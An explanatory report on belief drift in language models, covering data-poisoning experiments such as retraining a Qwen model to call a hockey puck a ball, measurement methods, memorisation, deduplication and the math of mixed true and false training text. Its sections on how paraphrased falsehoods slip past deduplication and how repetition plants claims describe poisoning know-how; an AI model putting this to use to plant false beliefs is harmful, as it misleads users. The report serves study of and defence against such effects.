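# How repeated exposure to biased or false claims shifts what language models say, and whether the shift lasts

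## What counts as a belief in a language model, and where exposure happens

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model's answer to a factual question depends on the text it has processed, and in part on how often that text repeats a particular claim. After enough repetition, a model can start to state a false or slanted claim as fact, a change researchers call belief drift or belief shift.

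In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) asked an openly available Qwen2.5 model to name the rubber object that hockey players hit back and forth, and it answered "puck". They then trained the model further on short texts that called the object a ball: an encyclopedia-style entry, a news item about a street hockey tournament, and a forum post by a coach. When they asked again, the model answered "ball".

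The rest of their table of answers is less consistent. Before the extra training, the same model answered "no" when asked whether a puck is the object that hockey players hit. When given four options, it picked "hockey stick", which was not among them. After the training, it still answered one version of the question by describing a small, hard disc of vulcanised rubber that slides across ice, which is a puck, though it didn't use the word. Whether the model believed "puck" before and "ball" afterwards therefore depends on what one counts as a belief and which question one asks.

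### How text reaches a model

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The smallest model in the hockey study has about half a billion weights.

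Training sets the model's weights. At each position in a training text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. (It tries to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token.) The adjustment doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a sentence that calls the puck a ball trains the model to predict "ball" in the same way that a correct sentence trains it to predict "puck".

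Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest, and it gives a model most of its factual knowledge. Continual pretraining trains an existing model on new text with the same next-token objective, usually to update its knowledge. Churina and colleagues did this for about 12,000 steps, each using four passages of up to 256 tokens. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as good answers to users' questions. It can update all the weights or, with a technique called LoRA, only a small added set.

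Text can also reach a model without any training, through the context window. This is the text the model can read while it answers: the conversation so far, any documents the user has pasted in, and the developer's instructions. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which they fetch documents, often through a web search, and add them to the context window before answering. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the effect of context as a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c) while the model's weights stay the same. The first is the probability of answer y to question x with nothing else in the window, and the second is the probability once some context c has accumulated.

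A change in the weights affects every later conversation with every user, while text in the context window affects only one session. When the user opens a new session, c is empty and the old probabilities return. However, some assistants store notes from past conversations and put them back into the window later, so a claim can affect one user's later sessions even though the weights have not changed.

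Repeating a claim to a deployed model does not change the model between updates. If a million people told a chatbot that hockey players hit a ball, the next person to ask in a fresh session would still get the same model. The repetition affects other users only if the claim leaves those sessions, such as when the developer trains the next version on the conversations or people publish the claim on web pages that a search tool then finds.

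Text that a model writes for itself also counts as context. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, distinguish the model, which is a set of weights, from the instance, which is those weights plus a particular text in the context window. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and after each stretch of reasoning they asked several times for a probability. About half of the variation in the reported probabilities came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. Two instances of the same model can therefore disagree without any change to its weights.

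### What "belief" means here

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) granted that models may not have beliefs in the sense that people do, but argued for using the word anyway, partly because strict definitions of belief would rule out many beliefs that people hold. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's behavioural definition, under which a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text consistent with P, when asked directly about P.

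In this report, a model's stated belief is the answer it gives when asked whether a claim is true, or which of several claims is true. Belief drift is a change in that answer, or in the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, after exposure to text while the facts stay the same. Neither term implies anything about inner experience.

This is a thin notion, and some authors ask for more. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, want accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before they count an internal state of a model as belief-like. For *Inside-Out* (2025), which speaks of knowledge, a model knows the answer to a question to the extent that it scores any correct answer above any plausible wrong one, however one phrases the question. By that standard the hockey model's hold on "puck" was shaky from the start. (How far a newly learned claim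 behaves like real knowledge is a further matter, which researchers call belief depth.)

To test whether "belief" is a useful word for language models, Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three settings: kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some requests were for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then checked whether a single hidden number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict the answers they had held back. For the most capable models it predicted them well, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. It did much worse for weaker models, some of which needed more confidence to act when the request described the action as a bet. Experiments that control a model's training text need models small enough to retrain, and Churina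 and colleagues used none larger than 7 billion weights. This makes drift harder to study, because a single answer is least informative for small models.

### Four measures

The simplest measure of belief is the model's stated answer, which users see and anyone can collect from any chatbot. Churina and colleagues sort stated answers into correct, poisoned (the false answer from the training texts) and ambiguous (everything else). But a stated answer shows only which option came first, not by how much.

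A rating on a scale gives some idea of how strongly a model agrees or disagrees with a statement. Geng and colleagues asked models to rate their agreement from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, and counted movement away from the starting position as positive. A model that goes from 80 to 60 scores +20, although it still agrees with the statement. But the rating is also generated text, so a model can produce a 60 even if nothing else in its behaviour matches that rating.

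Some studies measure a model's actions instead of its stated answers, such as whether a model that endorses veganism books a vegan restaurant or a steakhouse. Geng and colleagues gave models a set of tools, each of which fitted one side of a disputed question, and had a second model judge which side the choice of tool implied. After debates with another model on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated answer in 54.7% of cases and its action in 40.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated answer in 24.9% of cases and its action in 40.0%. GPT-5 was therefore about twice as malleable as Claude in its stated answers, but the two models changed their actions at nearly the same rate.

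*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a formal test for this gap. If a model's actions carry information about the true state of affairs that its reported probabilities lack, then the model must, in the paper's phrase, "know more than they say", and those probabilities cannot be all that drives its actions.

The log-likelihood preference goes behind the generated text to the probabilities themselves. It is the difference

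log p(true answer) − log p(false answer),

which is positive when the model prefers the true answer and negative when it prefers the false one. Suppose a researcher measures it three times as a model trains on a false claim. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Stage | p(true) | p(false) | Preference | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 0.90 | 0.02 | +3.81 | true |
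| After some exposure | 0.55 | 0.30 | +0.61 | true |
| After more exposure | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.41 | false |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, its stated answer is right both before and after the first step, even though the odds in favour of the truth drop from 45:1 to less than 2:1. The preference falls by 3.2 in that step and by only about 1.0 in the next, which flips the answer. A study that counts only flipped answers would place the change at the second step and miss most of it. Repeated sampling would help, since a chatbot that draws its answers at random in proportion to their probability would give the false answer 2% of the time at first and 30% of the time after the first step.

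This measure usually penalizes answers longer than a token or two, because each further token multiplies in another probability below one. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.6 scores 0.216, which is lower than a one-token answer with probability 0.25, even though each of its tokens is far more probable. Churina and colleagues add up the logarithms over all tokens and say this makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it does not. Few of their answers are longer than one token, so the problem has little effect on their results. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) scores whole sentences and divides each score by the number of tokens, which is the usual remedy.

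The difference also ignores every answer outside the pair. Probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 give the same preference as 0.60 and 0.30, though in the first case the model would almost never give either answer. For this reason, *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can tell human from machine writing, set aside conditions in which the two answers together received less than 30% of the probability. For reasoning models, it also closed the reasoning section before the model could write in it, so that the next word had to be the answer. This makes the measurement possible, but the result describes the model without its reasoning, which is not how people use it.

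A model's log-likelihood preference is no more its "real" belief than its stated answer is, so a careful study reports both. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) compared the two measures on grammar questions. Four models gave prompted answers steady enough to use, and in three of them the measures did not differ significantly. In the fourth, a small Google model called Gemma 3 4B, scoring by probability gave more correct answers than prompting did. A fifth model, which narrowly missed the cutoff for steadiness, showed the reverse, with 98.6% correct when prompted and 88.6% by probability.

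### The illusory truth effect in people

People also come to accept what they hear often. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes the 1977 experiment in which Hasher and colleagues first reported this. College students rated the validity of 60 statements across three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated across sessions, and others appeared only once. The students rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether they were true or false. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

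Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants already knew. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

The effect is modest, though. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated a difference of 0.37 standard deviations between repeated and new statements, after correcting for signs that small studies without a positive result were missing from the literature. Repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer, and explicitly labeling a statement "false" can remove the effect.

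The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. The habit has some justification. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out that people tend to seek out sources they trust, so a statement they have met before may well be more likely to be true than a new one, though advertisers can exploit this. Fluency is probably not the full explanation. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports mixed results for other ways of making a statement easier to process, such as printing it in higher contrast. A rival account holds that repetition strengthens the links between the concepts in a statement, which makes the statement more coherent in memory.

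The analogy with language models concerns input and output. In both cases, repetition makes a plausible falsehood more acceptable, sometimes despite earlier knowledge. Churina and colleagues followed Fazio's work in taking their general-knowledge questions from a published set of norms, but they cite the human effect "purely as motivation, not equivalence".

It is right to be careful when comparing how repetition affects people and language models, because the mechanisms have little in common. In people, repetition makes a claim seem truer as a side effect of a slight error in judgement. Training is meant to make repeated text more probable, and a model that did not become more likely to produce "ball" after thousands of texts about balls would have failed to train. The effects of delay also differ. *The Trajectory of Truth* explains that if fluency, or ease of processing, causes the human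 effect, the effect should shrink with time, because fluency is greatest for what people have seen recently. A model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. Repetition inside a conversation looks closer to the laboratory experiment, and researchers have tested models for the effect in that setting. But the earlier statements are still in the context window when the question comes, so the model can draw on them directly, while a student tested two weeks later has to rely on memory.

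### What a study must rule out

A difference between a model's answers on two dates is weak evidence of drift. The hockey model gave contradictory answers to the open question and the yes/no question before anyone had trained it on anything false. A researcher who had asked the open question before training and the yes/no question afterward would have reported a change that had not occurred.

Sensitivity to wording is a large problem even when a model seems confident. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reworded benchmark problems without changing their meaning, and 18.5% of the correct answers in which models had been most confident became wrong. The order of the options also affects answers, so *Represented but misread* asks every question in both orders and averages the results. A drift study needs many phrasings of each question, with the same phrasings used before and after exposure, and ideally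 some that do not resemble the training texts. Churina and colleagues used ten formats, including fill-in-the-blank and true-or-false.

Answers also vary by chance, because models usually sample them and can respond differently to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measured traits such as self-interest, rather than factual claims, before and after fine-tuning. It found that the models' own randomness made up 73% to 96% of the variability in its reply-by-reply comparisons. Researchers can account for this randomness by asking each question many times and comparing the unchanged model with itself to see how much apparent drift arises by chance. The log-likelihood preference avoids sampling noise, but wording can still affect it.

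A model's answer may also change because the world has changed, as when it correctly names a new prime minister after an update. Experiments avoid this problem by using facts that cannot change, such as the atomic number of gold or the year the First World War ended. Audits of chatbots on current affairs cannot do this, so they need a dated record of what was true when. A model that never revised its answers would pass every test for drift but give outdated answers about current affairs. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, addresses a related problem. It scores whether a model registers a user's genuine change of mind separately from whether the model shifts towards the user's view without evidence. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other.

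People rate familiar things as more likeable or important as well as truer, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. If a model gives higher ratings to anything repeated, a higher truth rating does not necessarily show a change in belief. Bouleimen and colleagues therefore collect ratings of importance, interest and sentiment alongside truth.

Finally, training changes a model whatever the text contains, so a model poisoned with false text should be compared with a copy trained the same way on clean text. Churina and colleagues ran this control for their 3-billion-weight model and reported its results on general benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a story, the control's score fell by about 0.15 to 0.17, which they describe as much milder than the decline from poisoning. But their average scores for the poisoned models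 of that size fell by 0.12 to 0.16. If the two sets of figures are in the same units, clean training lowered scores about as much as training on false text did. Scores fell further in the 7-billion-weight model, but they report no clean control for it.

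## How repetition in training text becomes stored knowledge

One sentence in a training set changes a language model very little, and much of that change fades as training continues on other text. A claim becomes stored knowledge when it is repeated often enough for the lasting part of each change to add up. Most of the evidence comes from studies of memorisation and of ordinary facts, but it is relevant to falsehoods too, because the training objective is the same whether a text is true or false, and several of the experiments used only invented facts.

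### One exposure, step by step

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "Mars underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership." If the model gives the start of "Zorgon's" a probability of 0.0001 after "under", the loss there, which is the negative natural log of that probability, is about 9.2. To reduce the loss, the training program computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If the same words came up again straight afterwards, that probability might be 0.0002 and the loss 8.5.

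In practice, the sentence shares its update with a batch of other text that can contain millions of tokens. The training program also carries part of each gradient over into the next few updates, so the gain from one sentence keeps growing after the model has processed it.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this process in OLMo, a family of models whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars, then resumed OLMo's pretraining with the passages inserted into the normal training text. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times word for word, and forty appeared ten times in different wordings. Repeated appearances were 100 training steps apart. After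 every step, the researchers measured the log-probability the model assigned to a short phrase at the end of each test sentence. Some test sentences came straight from the passages, some were rewordings, and others required the model to combine several facts.

Each exposure immediately raised the log-probability, most for the exact sentences and least for those that combined facts. The log-probability then fell as training continued on other text. This can happen even when the other text doesn't contradict the passage, because every update changes weights that many texts share. But part of each gain remained at the next exposure, so the gains accumulated.

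A 7-billion-parameter model learned more from each exposure to a fact than a 1-billion-parameter model did. But a model late in its pretraining learned no more per exposure than it had earlier. Chang and colleagues infer that models trained on more text know more because they have been exposed to more facts often enough to learn them, not because they learn more from each exposure.

These gains can build up for some time before the model's stated answer changes. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed OLMo through 40 saved versions and found that the correct name was among the leading candidates fairly early in training, but not yet ranked first. A repeated falsehood could presumably also spend a long time among the candidates.

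### How the gains add up

A simplified example shows why the gap between exposures matters so much. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Let each exposure add g to the log-probability of a claim, and let a fraction r of the total gain survive until the next exposure. The level just after the nth exposure is then

g(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r),

which tends to g/(1 − r) as the exposures continue.

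| Exposures | Level at r = 0.5 | Level at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00g | 1.00g |
| 2 | 1.50g | 1.90g |
| 5 | 1.94g | 4.10g |
| 10 | 2.00g | 6.51g |
| 50 | 2.00g | 9.95g |
| Limit | 2g | 10g |

Suppose the claim becomes the model's most probable answer once its log-probability has risen by 5g. This happens on the seventh exposure if r = 0.9, but never happens if r = 0.5, however long training goes on. The value of r depends on the spacing between exposures. A claim that keeps 0.9 of its gain over one interval keeps only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, over an interval ten times as long, which lowers its ceiling from 10g to about 1.5g. Under these assumptions, how often a claim appears matters more than its total number of appearances.

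Forgetting slows as more training steps pass since the last exposure. Chang and colleagues found that the model loses roughly the same share of the original gain each time the number of steps since the last exposure grows tenfold. For exact copies, in a 7-billion-weight model partway through pretraining, that share was 25%. Their fit implies that the model keeps about 85% of the gain after 10 steps, 60% after 100 and 35% after 1,000. Constant-rate decay, which removes the same fraction of what is left at every step, would leave only about 2% after 1,000 steps if it matched the first two figures. So the gain that remains after the steep early loss lasts much longer than the simple example suggests.

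The paper mistakenly calls this relationship a power law. The mistake matters because a decaying power law never reaches zero, whereas Chang and colleagues fitted a straight line against the logarithm of time, which does. They use the time it takes to reach zero as a "learnability threshold" and argue that a fact repeated at longer intervals will never appear in the model's answers, however long the model is trained. For exact copies, the line reaches zero about 100 billion tokens after the last exposure. But they followed the model for only about 6 billion tokens, so the threshold is far outside their data, and the curve may well flatten before reaching it. They caution that the true threshold may differ from their estimate.

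Batch size also affects learning and forgetting. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure produced a larger gain that faded faster and was projected to disappear completely after roughly 3 billion tokens. Experiments on false claims often use far smaller batches than commercial pretraining does. In their hockey experiment, for example, Churina and colleagues updated the model on four passages at a time. If the trend holds at that batch size, such experiments overstate both the effect of one exposure and how fast it fades.

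### How many copies it takes to memorise a text

Earlier research tested which parts of the training text finished models could reproduce. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable if a model produces it exactly when prompted with the text that preceded it in training. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion weights and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages and code. They sorted sequences from the Pile by how often each occurred, from twice to about 900 times, and checked whether the models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of each.

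Each doubling of the number of copies added about the same number of percentage points to the share of extractable sequences. The models rarely reproduced texts with only a few copies. Among sequences that occurred 100 times, the model with 2.7 billion weights completed 53.6% when given the 150 preceding tokens. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised the share of sequences that the largest model completed, from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450.

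Some of these sequences were easy to guess, such as runs of numbers. To find out how many, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

Later work has confirmed the direction of these effects many times. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the link between repetition and extractable memorisation the most widely corroborated result in this literature. *Shared Path* (2025) found that longer prompts and larger models also bring out more memorised text in multilingual models, though in one model type the largest model memorised less than a smaller one. How fast memorisation rises with repetition is less settled. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites a study that found it rises superlinearly, meaning faster than the number of copies.

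The exact numbers differ between kinds of model. Carlini and colleagues repeated their test on T5, a family of models that learn by filling in missing text. A T5 model with 3 billion weights memorised only 3.5% of the sequences that occurred 100 times. T5 also memorised a larger share of the sequences that occurred about 140 times than of those that occurred about 180 times, apparently because many in the less frequent group were mostly blank space.

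That oddity points to a weakness in the original design, which did not assign the number of copies at random. The texts that recur hundreds of times in a web collection include software licences and other boilerplate, which may be easy to learn for other reasons. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed this problem by inserting the repeated texts themselves and deciding at random which book passages, biographies and test questions would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

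In experiments, memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. Models memorised a password that appeared once in a small corpus better than the same password appearing once in a larger one. This fits the forgetting curve, because spreading the same number of copies through five times as much text makes the gaps between them five times as long. Models trained on an inserted text only early in pretraining could also forget it. The number of web pages that repeat a falsehood is therefore hard to interpret on its own. A thousand pages would be a lot in a specialised corpus of a few billion tokens, but very little in the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3.

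### Common facts and rare ones

A model may be able to recite a string without knowing the fact it states. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared how accurately models answered trivia questions with how many training documents were relevant to each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

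The count is crude. Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of 300 documents by hand and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. The count also does not separate documents that state the right answer from documents that deny it. The study shows only that accuracy rises with the amount of text that links two names, in collections where most of that text is presumably correct. There is no obvious reason the same mechanism would not work for a false link.

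Questions about rare subjects don't seem to be inherently harder, since people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, although they had the relevant Wikipedia pages to consult. The retraining experiment is better evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. They then deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a new model on what was left. The new model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and about the same on those that had few.

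The experiment has a flaw, though, because the deletions also shortened training. They removed about 30% of C4, so the new model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues say they allowed for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but that does not correct for the shorter training. Comparing the models on the untouched questions would have shown how much of the drop it caused. Still, a slight general decline is unlikely to explain a large drop that appears mainly on questions with many deleted documents.

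Larger models did better, but accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need a quintillion weights to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their introduction gives the figure as a quadrillion, a thousand times lower. Both numbers extrapolate so far beyond the models tested that they are best taken as a sign of how hard the problem looked in 2022.

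More recent studies suggest that frequency is important but not decisive. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and found that frequency alone did not explain which ones the model learned and forgot. It suggests that when a fact first appears and how the text refers to its subject may also matter.

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that how often a subject had appeared in a model's original training text was the strongest predictor of whether the model learned new information about it during continual pretraining. Models learned little or nothing new about rare subjects. They did learn about common ones, but the gains did not last. In one run, a 1-billion-weight Llama model trained on the same documents 100 times. Its recall of the facts peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed, although it never became worse at predicting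 the documents themselves, so the training loss did not reveal the problem. One therefore cannot assume that more repetition always makes a claim easier for a model to recall.

### Limited capacity

A model with a finite number of weights can store only a finite amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and trained models from scratch only on these biographies. Because the values are random, the information is easy to count. Recording which of 200 cities a person was born in takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and a whole biography contains 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

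The models stored about 2 bits per weight when the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per weight when it stated each fact 100 times. Each statement of a fact counts as one exposure, whatever its wording. Facts about 10 million people come to about 476 million bits, so a model would need roughly 240 million weights to store them after 1,000 exposures and about twice as many after 100. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that one pass through a large web crawl exposes a model a million times to the fact that Washington, D.C., is the capital of the United States.

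Other estimates of capacity are higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 figure of about 3.6 bits per weight from Morris and colleagues, and gives a range of 2 to 4. A single false claim takes up almost none of this capacity. Even at 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, and a false birthplace needs fewer than ten bits.

Other training text can reduce how many facts a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures. Putting the same marker at the start of every useful text, much as a web domain name might identify a page from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. The models learned to prioritize marked text without being told to. Because that text was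 dense with repeated facts that were all invented, a website that consistently published the same falsehoods might well benefit from its domain name in the same way.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a model's recall of facts can rise abruptly as those facts make up more of its training text. They mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million weights recalled almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% of the mixture or less, and its recall began to climb only above 30%. A 410-million-weight model, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing at 30% and about 80% at 40%. Similar jumps occurred in models of up to 6.9 billion weights.

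More training barely helped below the threshold. With the biographies at 20% of the mixture, Gu and colleagues kept training the smallest of these models until it had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times, and its recall was still near zero. The model should have had ample capacity, since the whole set would have filled only around a tenth of it if each biography carried about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's.

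Gu and colleagues explain this by imagining an ideal learner that spends each unit of capacity where it lowers the overall loss the most. Suppose biographies make up a share s of the text. One more unit of capacity lowers the loss on biographies by b, or the loss on web text by w. The learner should store biographies only if

s × b > (1 − s) × w.

The model does best by using all its capacity for web text until biographies reach that share of the training data, when it abruptly becomes better to store biographies too. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so it gains less from using more capacity there (w is smaller), and the threshold falls at a lower share. Gu and colleagues predicted that the threshold follows a power law in model size, and their tests on the invented biographies and on facts from Wikipedia supported this.

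Fading between exposures could also keep recall low, as the simplified example showed, but it seems unlikely to be the whole explanation here. In the 3,000-exposure run, each biography appeared about once every 170 million tokens, which is hundreds of times more often than the threshold Chang and colleagues estimated, once every 100 billion tokens. The comparison is loose because their model was 100 times larger.

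A falsehood need not fill a third of the training text for a model to learn it. The percentages cover hundreds of thousands of biographies together, and each person accounted for a tiny part of the total. Learning depends on how often each fact appears. Gu and colleagues raised recall by removing some of the biographies, so that the remaining ones appeared more often within the same share of the text. A campaign that repeats one false claim concentrates exposure in the same way, so it may succeed with a very small share of the corpus.

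### Exact copies and varied wording

A model gains different kinds of knowledge from exact copies of a passage than from reworded versions. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, exact copies produced larger immediate gains, even on reworded test sentences, but those gains tended to fade faster, and both sets of passages ended at a similar level. The model trained on varied wording also did nearly as well on reworded sentences as on the original ones. The gains faded at only slightly different rates. Partway through pretraining, they fell by 25% per tenfold increase in training steps for exact copies and 21% for varied ones. Late in pretraining, on questions that combined several facts, the gains from varied passages faded slightly faster.

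The contrast is much sharper when someone asks for a fact in a new form. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, who draw on their earlier work, a model trained on one fixed biography per person can memorise it word for word and still be able to use almost none of its facts to answer questions. A model trained on the same facts in many wordings can answer such questions after some fine-tuning on examples.

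The likely reason is that training makes each token more probable given the text before it. If a biography always has the same wording, the model can learn to predict the birth date from the exact words before it. A question like "When is Anya's birthday?" contains almost none of those words, so it does little to prompt the date. When the wording and sentence order change every time, only the name and the mention of a birth reliably come before the date, so training has to connect the date to them. Carlini and colleagues' finding about prompt length fits this account. Models often reproduce memorized text verbatim only when prompted with a long stretch of the original, which few users would type.

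Varied wording does not take up more of a model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write 40 versions of each biography, and the trained model's capacity per weight stayed about the same. Capacity was slightly lower when the wording was fixed, because a model trained repeatedly on the same sentences uses some of its capacity to store their exact wording.

A false story that 500 people retell in their own words should therefore be more likely to change a model's answers than one false article that 500 websites copy. However, all of this evidence comes from facts about invented people and places, where the model had no earlier knowledge and no text contradicted the facts.

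### What removing duplicates does

Developers usually delete repeated text before pretraining, a step called deduplication. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4. Models they trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

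Suppose 500 news sites publish the same agency report, and the report contains an error. Deduplication should leave one copy, or a few if some sites edited it, so the error appears in the training data about as often as a statement published once. The software would treat an accurate report the same way, because it compares strings of text without checking whether they are true. But if 500 journalists each repeat the error in their own words, the strings differ and all 500 articles stay in the training data.

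Deduplication is incomplete even for exact copies. Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on the original C4 with models trained on deduplicated versions, one of which left out every 50-token string that occurred more than once. Deduplication cut memorisation from 3.6% to 1.2% for sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original, but it stopped helping for sequences with more than about 100. They suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates, and the more copies a text has, the more likely it is that some will remain. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) likewise found that deduplication had only slightly reduced the total amount of memorised text extractable from Pythia, another family of open models.

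Lightly edited copies get through deduplication more easily than exact ones, and they still add to memorisation. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers inserted ten versions of a passage into a model's training text and tested how well they could tell that the model had trained on it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.90 when the versions were identical and 0.87 when each had four tokens replaced. Spacing the replacements evenly could keep the shared stretches too short for a typical deduplication tool to detect. *Merlin* (2026), which summarises later results from the same project, reports that an inexact copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one.

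Full paraphrases are even harder to catch, and they do more than any other form of repetition to make a claim usable by the model. A tool that compared meanings instead of strings could remove them, but it would also remove much of the repetition through which models learn true facts. Kandpal and colleagues' retrained model gives some idea of the effect, since it lost the most accuracy on the questions whose answers had appeared most often on the web.

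## Which claim a model adopts when its sources disagree

In most of the memorisation experiments, nothing in the training text contradicted the facts, but when a false claim appears on the web, the true one usually does too. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 texts that are identical until they name the object hockey players hit, which 700 call a "puck" and 300 call a "ball". The training objective determines what the model learns from this mixture, and it doesn't depend on which word is right.

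### Why a model copies the proportions

Let q be the share of texts that assert the false claim, which Churina and colleagues call the poison ratio, and let p be the probability the model gives to the false answer. If there are only two possible answers, the true one gets 1 − p. Each false text costs the model −log p and each true text costs −log(1 − p), so the average loss is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

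The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. The loss rises on either side, so it is lowest when the probability the model assigns to the false answer equals that answer's share of the texts.

In the hockey example, the lowest possible average loss is 0.61, at p = 0.3. A model nearly certain of "puck", with p = 0.01, would have an average loss of 1.39, because its loss would be 4.6 on each of the 300 false texts. Further training on the mixture would raise its probability of "ball" to 30%.

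This baseline result holds only if the text before the disputed word gives no clue about which version follows, the true and false texts are shuffled together, and the model has enough exposure and spare capacity to learn the mixture.

The two-answer version also assumes that all the false texts give the same wrong answer. If 400 texts say "puck" and the other 600 are split evenly among six wrong words, "puck" gets a probability of 0.4 and each wrong word gets 0.1. The most probable answer is then correct even though most of the texts are wrong. If all 600 say "ball", the most probable answer is false. False texts are therefore more likely to change a model's answer when they repeat the same claim than when they make different ones.

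### From proportions to answers

The software that runs a model has to turn these probabilities into an answer, a step called decoding. If it always picks the likelier option, the model never gives the false answer at q = 0.3 and always gives it at q = 0.6. It can also draw the answer at random, usually after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With two one-token answers and p = q, the false answer comes up with probability

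q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T)).

At T = 0.5 this is q²/(q² + (1 − q)²).

| Share of false texts | Always the likelier answer | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 15.5% | 30% |
| 45% | 0% | 40.1% | 45% |
| 60% | 100% | 69.2% | 60% |
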